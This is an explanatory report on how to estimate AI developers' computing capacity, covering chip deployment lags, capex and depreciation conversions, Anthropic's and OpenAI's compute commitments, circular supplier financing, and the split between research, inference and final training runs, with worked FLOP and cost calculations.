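Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach the data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and later said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings. Cloud companies have a strong incentive to install chips quickly, because a quarter's worth of new chips in storage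 is billions of dollars of hardware earning nothing.

New designs can take longer. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025, even after the cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI assumes a typical lag of one quarter, ranging from half a quarter to two quarters, but says detailed evidence is lacking.

The effect of a lag depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If the fleet grows by a factor g each year, the share in operation is

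share running = g^(−lag in years)

Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so a one-quarter lag would leave 72% of it running at the end of the year. Epoch estimates 69%, with a range of 55% to 88%. The same lag would leave more than 95% of a fleet growing 20% a year running.

This assumes that the delay before use is the same for every chip. If a third of the chips are used immediately and the rest a year later, applying the typical one-year lag to all of them would underestimate a fast-growing fleet, because newly bought chips make up so much of it.

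### SpaceXAI's chips from its capital expenditure

SpaceX is a good test of the capex formula because it has disclosed both its spending and most of its chips. Its AI segment had capex of $5.633 billion in 2024 and $12.727 billion in 2025, according to its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*. The filing attributes the 2025 increase to data centres, so the AI share is probably close to 100%, even though the segment includes the social network X.

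At a hardware share of 68%, the $18.4 billion bought $12.5 billion of hardware. If SpaceX divided this evenly between Hoppers and Blackwells, and a Hopper with its server cost $30,000 (roughly the middle of the prices that Epoch has collected), the result is about 500,000 H100e:

- $6.26 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 209,000 H100e of Hoppers
- $6.26 billion ÷ $21,700 ≈ 288,000 H100e of Blackwells

The chips at Colossus came to about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. The formula's result is about 10% too low.

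The estimate for the next quarter has a similar error. Capex of $7.723 billion in the first three months of 2026 converts to about 242,000 H100e, but the phase of Colossus 2 that opened by April had about 278,000. SpaceX may have paid less for hardware, or spent a smaller share on buildings, than assumed here. Outside investors also own part of Colossus 2, so some of the money for its chips may not have appeared in SpaceX's capex.

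SpaceXAI uses some computing outside Colossus, which Epoch estimates at 30,000 to 120,000 H100e, based partly on the growth of cloud and infrastructure expenses in the prospectus. Epoch's total for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 is 635,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 587,000 to 787,000. This total involves very little guesswork apart from the outside computing and a one-in-three chance that some of the next phase was already running.

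By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e. Subtracting Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic was already using part of Colossus 2.

### Depreciation and useful lives

When a company doesn't publish its capex on AI, its depreciation may reveal what its chips cost. Most companies spread the cost of equipment evenly over its useful life, so

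purchase cost = yearly depreciation × useful life

SpaceX's depreciation on GPUs rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. Epoch assumes that the equipment at Colossus has a useful life of six years. On that assumption, SpaceX was depreciating GPUs worth about $10 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, averaged over each year.

The known chips suggest a smaller amount. The first 100,000 Hoppers went into service in September 2024, so 2025 had eight more months of depreciation on them than 2024. The second 100,000 were in service for about eleven months of 2025, and the 110,000 GB200s for about three. If the 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 were in service for half the year, and each Hopper cost $30,000 and each Blackwell $45,000 with its server, the average cost of the hardware in service rose by only $6.7 billion from 2024 to 2025. A useful life of four years would fit much better than six, unless SpaceX's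 figure also covers GPUs elsewhere or equipment that these prices leave out. If the useful life is four years, using six would overestimate the hardware by about half.

Broader measures of depreciation are even harder to use. SpaceX reports its AI segment's loss both with and without depreciation, share-based pay, restructuring and impairment. The difference between the two figures is a poor estimate of a year's depreciation on chips. It was $5.1 billion in 2025, but it was $5.2 billion in 2023, when the segment's capex was only $463 million.

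Epoch estimates that AI chips likely last three to six years. The fall in H100 rental prices up to October 2025 supports a shorter life. GB200s also provide about 75% more H100e per megawatt than H100s, so an owner short of power has a reason to replace old chips that still work.

Events in 2026 support a longer estimate of chip life. H100 rental prices rose, and Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are Hoppers. Epoch assumes CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older ones is strong. This shows that old chips remain valuable when computing is scarce, but the scarcity may not last. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so no H100 has yet completed six years of service.

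Foxconn's figures for Vera Rubin fit either view. Hardware depreciation is six times the $1.3 billion annual power bill, or $7.8 billion a year. This implies a life of about four years if it covers only the server racks, or about six if it covers the whole $47 billion.

The assumed lifetime of the IT equipment greatly affects yearly costs. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* models a data centre with a gigawatt of GB200s and puts its annual cost at about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, or $7 billion if it lasts seven. The assumed lifetime matters much less for counting chips from purchases, because chips more than three years old make up only about 2% of a fleet that grows as fast as Google's did in 2025.

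### Dividing a parent's fleet

Neither Google nor Meta says how many of its chips go to its AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates the laboratories' capacity at the end of 2025 as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the parent | 4.98 million H100e (4.25 to 5.85 million) | 2.31 million H100e (1.87 to 2.84 million) |
| Share running | 69% (55% to 88%) | 74% (62% to 91%) |
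| Running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Laboratory's share | 46% (32% to 67%) | 52% (33% to 81%) |
| Rented from other companies | None counted | 91,000 (0 to 279,000) |
| Laboratory's capacity | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | 996,000 (606,000 to 1.64 million) |

Most entries are medians from a simulation, so they don't multiply exactly.

Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025, although it is unclear whether she was measuring chips, power or money. The cloud half includes some DeepMind computing, because Google's business customers use its Gemini models there. Epoch assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

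0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Both percentages are Epoch's estimates, not figures from Google. For the 35%, Epoch reasons that Google sells fewer AI services to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI, so Gemini probably used less than 1 million H100e for those services. For the 57%, it points to Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, which appears to be close to OpenAI's research budget. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's computing went to DeepMind's training. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the even split, because together they would leave only a tenth of Google's computing for consumer Gemini and all other internal uses.

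The evidence for Meta is weaker. In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its core business. The laboratory could still have received more than half of the chips, because core-business spending includes things other than AI. For example, if 70% of capex was for AI and the core business took 51% of capex, including all of the 30% that was not for AI, then AI for the core business would be 21% of capex. That is 30% of the AI spending, which leaves up to 70% for the laboratory.

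Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the computing Meta added that year to the laboratory. Epoch describes its range of 33% to 80% as rough and "vibe-sy". Epoch's estimate for Meta excludes the company's custom chips, which Epoch considers a minor source of capacity in 2025.

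Most of the uncertainty comes from these guesses. When independent factors multiply, the squares of the widths of their ranges on a logarithmic scale add up. For DeepMind, the laboratory's share contributes about 63% of the total, the deployment lag 25% and the size of Google's fleet 12%. For Meta's own chips, the laboratory's share contributes about 71%. Knowing exactly how many chips Google owned would only reduce the ratio between the top and bottom of DeepMind's range from 2.5 to 2.4.

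## How much compute multi-year commitments and announced projects represent

Capital expenditure and rental bills measure chips that companies have already bought or rented. Forecasts of capacity in 2027 and later depend on contracts and announcements, whose totals can be many times a year's spending. Anthropic's commitments of $900.9 billion are about 23 times its annualized compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

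### Anthropic's contracts and their totals

Between late September and 10 November 2026, news reports gave totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of these totals are accurate, but they count different contracts.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks it down into $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion with xAI (SpaceXAI) and more than $20 billion with AMD. Anthropic can't easily cancel the first four, which make up 80% of the total. The AMD amount is an estimate.

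The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers cloud agreements, including up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, that the $518 billion excludes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* lists Broadcom's leases under the same $450 billion, but the five amounts in its list add up to almost $500 billion. The leases must be in addition to the $450 billion, which would also explain the article's overall figure of more than $600 billion.

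By the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, it had signed more contracts. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, which InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* valued at up to $45 billion, had reached $120.5 billion, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft had risen to $44.9 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists seven contracts totaling $637 billion. Tom's Hardware also counts AMD and a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

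Anthropic's own total first appeared a week later, in an amendment that Boston 25 News covered in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Draft prospectus | Cloud agreements, without Broadcom's leases |
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners, with xAI at its cap |
| $637 billion | 26 October | Seven named contracts, with SpaceXAI at its higher cap |
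| $782 billion to $807 billion | 26 October | The same seven, plus two estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Mint separately reports arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Including them brings the last figure to about $1.05–1.08 trillion, which is the range to compare with Tom's Hardware's $782–807 billion.

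UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune article, gives another total and dates $417 billion of it to the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, because Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchases, excluding equipment leases, at about $55 billion at the end of 2025 and $265.6 billion six months later.

### When the money falls due

Anthropic has disclosed enough about timing to support a rough schedule for the $900.9 billion. The second and third rows below are based on the assumption that half of it is due by the end of 2030.

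| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $380 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $450 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic's commitments drop after 2030 because it has not yet signed most of its contracts for those years, so the drop doesn't mean that it expects to need less computing. According to Tom's Hardware, the company links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its commitments are therefore a reasonable guide to the next year or two, but a poor one after that.

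Many of the longest commitments are probably for buildings and power rather than chips, because few chips would be worth renting for 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors found a lease of that length, for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, in a July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company.

### From contracts to chips

A forecaster can convert a set of contracts into capacity in four steps:

1. List each contract's amount, start date and length, whether the amount is a minimum, a cap or an estimate, and who can cancel.
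2. Spread the amount over the years according to the delivery schedule.
3. Reduce each year's amount for the chance that someone cancels or that the data centre isn't ready.
4. Divide by the price expected in that year for that kind of capacity.

For each contract, this gives

H100e = full yearly rate × share delivered × chance of continuing ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Tom's Hardware gives the terms of Anthropic's four largest contracts with named suppliers. The last column shows each amount divided evenly over its term, except for the SpaceXAI figure, which is 12 times the full monthly fee of about $3.1 billion.

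| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? | Full yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract | $11.0 billion |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract | $15.6 billion |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default | $32.2 billion |
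| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | $37.2 billion |

Tom's Hardware's method of spreading contracts evenly across years gives $103 billion a year with Microsoft's contract included. Anthropic's schedule covers more contracts but shows only $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Suppliers deliver capacity gradually, so an even spread overstates what is due in the early years. The schedule may also leave out months of SpaceXAI rent that Anthropic could still cancel.

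For 2027, we assume that Amazon and Google provide on average 70% of the capacity that their full yearly rates would pay for, and that Broadcom provides 40% because many of its chips arrive only during the year. SpaceXAI expects to deliver everything by December 2026.

The initial periods of the SpaceXAI agreements end in January and March 2027. Because cancelling requires 90 days' notice, Anthropic has to pay for about the first five months of 2027 on average. If there is a 70% chance that the rental continues through the other seven months, the expected payment is 83% of the full-year amount.

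The price of $1.50 per H100e-hour used for Amazon and Google is a little above the price of long contracts in 2025. A lower price of $1.00 is more appropriate for Broadcom, because its leases cover equipment while other companies supply the buildings, power and operations.

SpaceXAI's price is higher. Anthropic first rented 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. If these are the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 95,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, they equal about 520,000 H100e and cost $3.30 per H100e-hour. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* gives the same fee for only 220,000 GPUs, roughly the number at Colossus 1 alone. That count would make each GPU appear almost 50% more expensive. If the later agreements cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, as Google's contract with SpaceX does, the average across all the agreements is about $3.90.

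| Supplier | Share delivered | Chance of continuing | Expected spending in 2027 | Average capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70% | 100% | $7.7 billion | 590,000 H100e |
| Google | 70% | 100% | $10.9 billion | 830,000 H100e |
| Broadcom | 40% | 100% | $12.9 billion | 1.47 million H100e |
| SpaceXAI | 100% | 83% | $30.7 billion | 900,000 H100e |
| Total | | | $62.2 billion | 3.8 million H100e |

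The same contracts would convert to 8.2 million H100e without the adjustments for delivery and cancellation, and with the 2025 price of $1.34 applied to everything. SpaceXAI receives half of the expected spending but supplies less than a quarter of the capacity. Broadcom's delivery schedule is the most important guess. If its chips arrive half as fast as assumed, the total falls by about 700,000 H100e.

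SpaceXAI can also cancel, and might if it needed the chips for its own models. Even a contract that neither side can easily cancel may not produce capacity on time. Lambda's contract with Anthropic is worth about $41.3 billion, but either company can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time.

A minimum commitment can also be far below what the customer eventually buys. InterCapital lists Anthropic's agreement with Amazon at up to 5 gigawatts. If Amazon filled that capacity with its Trainium2 chips, it would provide about 3.8 million H100e, and the minimum of $11 billion a year would come to only 33 cents per H100e-hour, which is implausibly cheap. Either Anthropic will pay much more than the minimum, or it will use much less than 5 gigawatts.

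The compute a contract provides in later years depends on whether it promises a sum of money or particular machines. If the price per H100e-hour falls by 20% a year, $11 billion buys three times as much capacity in the sixth year as in the first. That could apply to Amazon's contract if Amazon passes on the lower prices. A five-year lease of particular chips provides the same number of H100e throughout.

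### OpenAI's spending plans

OpenAI's announced totals have gone up and down since 2025, partly because they measure different things. Stargate, announced in January 2025, was a $500 billion plan to build data centres. CNA describes its costs as shared among OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so OpenAI's own share was only part of the $500 billion.

Later that year, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. By February 2026, the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*.

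Part of this drop of more than half may be a real cut, but the two figures also seem to count different costs. $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the full cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre. Cloud companies would pay most of that at the start and recover it through years of rent. If a data centre opens in 2029, its whole construction cost counts towards the $1.4 trillion, but only a year or two of its rent falls before the end of 2030.

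Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported in July that the projection had risen again, to $750 billion, and attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud companies. Stan's (2026) *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* reports $856 billion, from an investor presentation of the same month. The $106 billion difference may arise because the higher figure covers infrastructure as well as computing.

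The effect on compute depends on when the extra spending happens. Suppose OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, as Brockman testified, and its spending then grows at a constant rate.

| Total for 2026 to 2030 | Spending in 2027 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $73 billion | $221 billion |
| $856 billion | $82 billion | $366 billion |

On this path, raising the total by 43% raises 2027 spending by only 13%. But spending in 2030 would exceed the $350 billion of revenue OpenAI projects for that year. The company may therefore be planning for spending to grow faster at first and slower later, which would put more of the increase in 2027.

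OpenAI also has to fund its compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company expects $840 billion of revenue over the five years and $262 billion of non-compute costs. With $856 billion of compute spending, that leaves it $278 billion short, and the $122 billion it raised in early 2026 could run out in 2028. If revenue came in 20% below plan and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow to $446 billion. OpenAI would then probably cut compute it had not yet contracted for, so a forecaster should give the $856 billion less weight than a contractual minimum.

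### Announced capacity and capacity on site

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 6% of the 30 gigawatts that Altman described. If its capacity doubled every year, it would reach 30 gigawatts around the end of 2029. Its capacity grew faster than that in 2024 and 2025, so the target isn't absurd.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's largest site, Project Rainier in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and more than 600 megawatts of IT power. That power is about an eighth of the 5 gigawatts in the Amazon agreement. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. At least one analyst says it serves Anthropic, but Epoch is less sure that Anthropic is the only user.

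Announcements often give a maximum for one quantity and a minimum for another. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs and bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. A million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e, but a gigawatt of TPUs at the average efficiency of Google's recent fleet provides only about 1 million. The power figure is the safer starting point because Anthropic gave a date for it.

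Announcements in dollars are harder to convert into compute. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack. If that sum includes chips, it pays for a little over a gigawatt. If it covers only buildings and power equipment, it could pay for about four gigawatts. In the second case, the sites might house the same chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, so adding the two projects together could count the same capacity twice.

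### Counting the same money twice

A cloud company's order backlog is the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. Its customers report those contracts as purchase commitments. Google's cloud backlog is hundreds of billions of dollars and includes its contract with Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors notes. Adding the backlog to Anthropic's commitments would therefore count at least part of the $114.5 billion twice.

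In November 2025 two of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to invest in it, Nvidia up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the Croatian outlet tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that Anthropic would also take up to a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems. The $20 billion in the last row below is based on the assumption that hardware accounts for two thirds of the $30 billion in rent.

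| Transaction | Amount | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Microsoft invest in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | The investors, and Anthropic as funding |
| Anthropic agrees to rent from Microsoft | $30 billion | Anthropic as a commitment, Microsoft as backlog |
| Microsoft buys Nvidia hardware | Perhaps $20 billion | Microsoft as capital expenditure, Nvidia as revenue |

The six entries add up to $130 billion, but Anthropic gets only $30 billion of computing. To avoid this overcounting, a forecaster should count at only one point in the chain, either where the chips are sold or where the AI developer rents them.

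A count based on the large companies' capital expenditure would probably miss some chip purchases. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of the debt. Those chips probably don't appear in the capital expenditure of Google or Anthropic.

### Circular finance

Critics argue that suppliers create some of the demand for their own products when they finance their customers. For example, under a March 2026 agreement, Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on equipment containing Broadcom's chips. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* puts the five-year lease at $125.2 billion, so the loan could cover about a third of it. AMD's similar deal combines an investment of up to $5 billion with 2 gigawatts of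 its chips, according to Forkast.

The terms could worsen any financial trouble at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate on Broadcom's loan rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. CNA adds that some defaults would make much of the rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a separate $63 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

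A chip bought with a supplier's money works as well as any other. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to offer this support to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some customers finance their purchases. Besides its revenue, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it did not expect to draw on Broadcom's loan before going public.

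The possible financing is also much smaller than the contracts. UA.News reports $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total is about a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to pay the three companies.

The reply seems stronger for 2027, because Anthropic can pay for a large amount of capacity without loans from its suppliers. The criticism matters more for later years. Weak demand for AI could reduce developers' revenue, suppliers' willingness to lend and data centre construction at the same time.

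A forecaster shouldn't treat contract cancellations as independent. If five contracts each have an 80% chance of continuing and cancellations are independent, the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%. If all five depend on the same demand for AI, that chance could be as high as 20%. The expected capacity is the same in both cases, but the second needs a separate low-capacity scenario.

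## From a stock of chips to training and research compute

A count of chips doesn't show what a company uses them for. AI developers divide their fleets among inference, experiments and final training runs, and they can move chips from one use to another. Forecasters usually estimate the division from spending, because companies disclose dollars more often than chips:

final-run spending = compute bill × research share × final runs' share of research

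OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Research compute made up 74% of that spending, and final training runs made up about 10% of research compute, or about 7% of the total.

At those shares, a company with an average of 1 million H100e would use about 265,000 for inference, 665,000 for experiments and other research, and 70,000 for final training runs. But these runs aren't spread evenly over the year. If the company did them all in three months, it would need about 280,000 H100e for those months.

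### Inference and research

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic below come from press reports, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai from their prospectuses.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $7.3 billion | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
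| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's $9 billion is a projection by the news site The Information, cited in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Subtracting it from the company's $16.3 billion cloud bill leaves the $7.3 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the cost of running models quadrupled in 2025. Four times the 2024 cost of $1.8 billion is $7.2 billion, which closely matches the $7.3 billion.

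Research may still have taken more than 55%. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that, according to OpenAI's leaked accounts, $10.59 billion of its 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft. If nearly all of that paid for computing, the $9 billion projection was too low.

The research share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025. At Anthropic it seems to have risen, from about 60% in 2025 to at least 66% in the first half of 2026, although the later figure includes the company's own use of Claude. These are the two largest examples, and they moved in opposite directions, so there is no trend to extrapolate. For a large developer that discloses nothing, 50% to 75% seems a reasonable range. Small developers can have much higher shares because they have few users to serve.

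OpenAI's plans fall within that range. In early 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion, or about two thirds, on training. Such plans can change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI had to buy capacity at short notice because demand for its products was higher than it expected. Since that capacity cost more per chip, inference probably used a smaller share of OpenAI's chips than of its spending.

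### How much of research goes to final runs

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI compares the $5 billion of research compute in 2024 with the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The window is later because OpenAI releases models some time after training them. The final runs cost about $480 million. The remaining 90% of the $5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

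GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster that trained it partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a training run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale) give about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so the 10% could easily be 5% or 20%.

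The $5 billion is also uncertain, because it depends on Epoch's assumption that OpenAI spread part of its research cost over two years. If OpenAI spread that part over four years, the research total was $7 billion and final runs took about 7% of it. If OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all, the total was $4 billion and final runs took 12%. None of these assumptions would make final runs the main use of research compute.

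To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai. They took research spending from the two prospectuses and the size of each training run from Epoch's database of AI models. They then converted each run into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

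The estimate uses a utilisation range of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and a price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour. It is the median result from 50,000 random combinations of these inputs.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute over about a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
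| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low, because the research spending in the calculation still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

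MiniMax's research total may also cover only nine months instead of a full year. Denain and Wu describe the $141 million as spending over four quarters, but Epoch's breakdown of the same prospectus gives $142 million for the nine months to September 2025. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in late 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct, a full year's spending was higher and the 22.6% share is too high. Z.ai's share is probably too high as well, since its research total covers payments to outside computing providers but not its own hardware.

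Utilisation is also uncertain for reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. It is lower in this stage because models generate large amounts of text. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles the estimated cost of the same number of FLOP, so the choice of range matters for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

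These shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15% (both utilisation rates are invented), final runs perform 18% of the FLOP.

Companies behind the frontier might devote a larger share to final runs, because they can copy ideas that the leaders had to test. MiniMax fits this account, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't settle the question, but they do show that a research budget shouldn't be treated as the cost of one training run.

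### From chips to FLOP

The size of a run in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100e for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about the size of the training run for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. The example uses 216 million chip-hours, which would cost $432 million at $2 per chip-hour.

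The peak speed in this formula must be for the same number format as the utilisation figure. An H100 can perform half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. The next table shows the same 100,000 chips over the same 90 days.

| Utilisation | Of 16-bit peak | Of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 15% | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

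Multiplying a chip count in H100e, which uses 8-bit speed, by a utilisation figure from a 16-bit run is a common mistake that doubles the answer.

Few companies publish enough to calculate their utilisation, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek did for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

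6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit format, so 17% is the better figure to use in a formula in H100e. At that utilisation, the 90-day example would give about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, half the first answer.

The same calculation can expose a mistaken input. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean the chips had run at three times their peak speed.

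The formula also works for a whole fleet. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of them did research and a tenth of those were on final training runs, an average of about 87,000 H100e would be producing new models. Over a year at 17% utilisation, they would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, shared among all the models OpenAI released. The 10% figure comes from 2024, so this estimate is only a starting point. OpenAI could also put a much larger part of its fleet into one run.

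### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's report also put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. People have often compared that amount with American companies' research budgets, or even their data centre investments, as if it were DeepSeek's full cost of developing the model.

The figure is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

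Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the amount of text V3 can handle at once took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek ran all this on what it called its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $2 an hour is an accounting convention rather than a price it paid. At $30,000 for each chip with its server, buying the cluster would have cost about $61 million.

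DeepSeek said the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out pay, the cost of data and the computing used to serve users. V3 learned some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the development of those models.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost was $2.9 million, because it assumed a lower price per hour.

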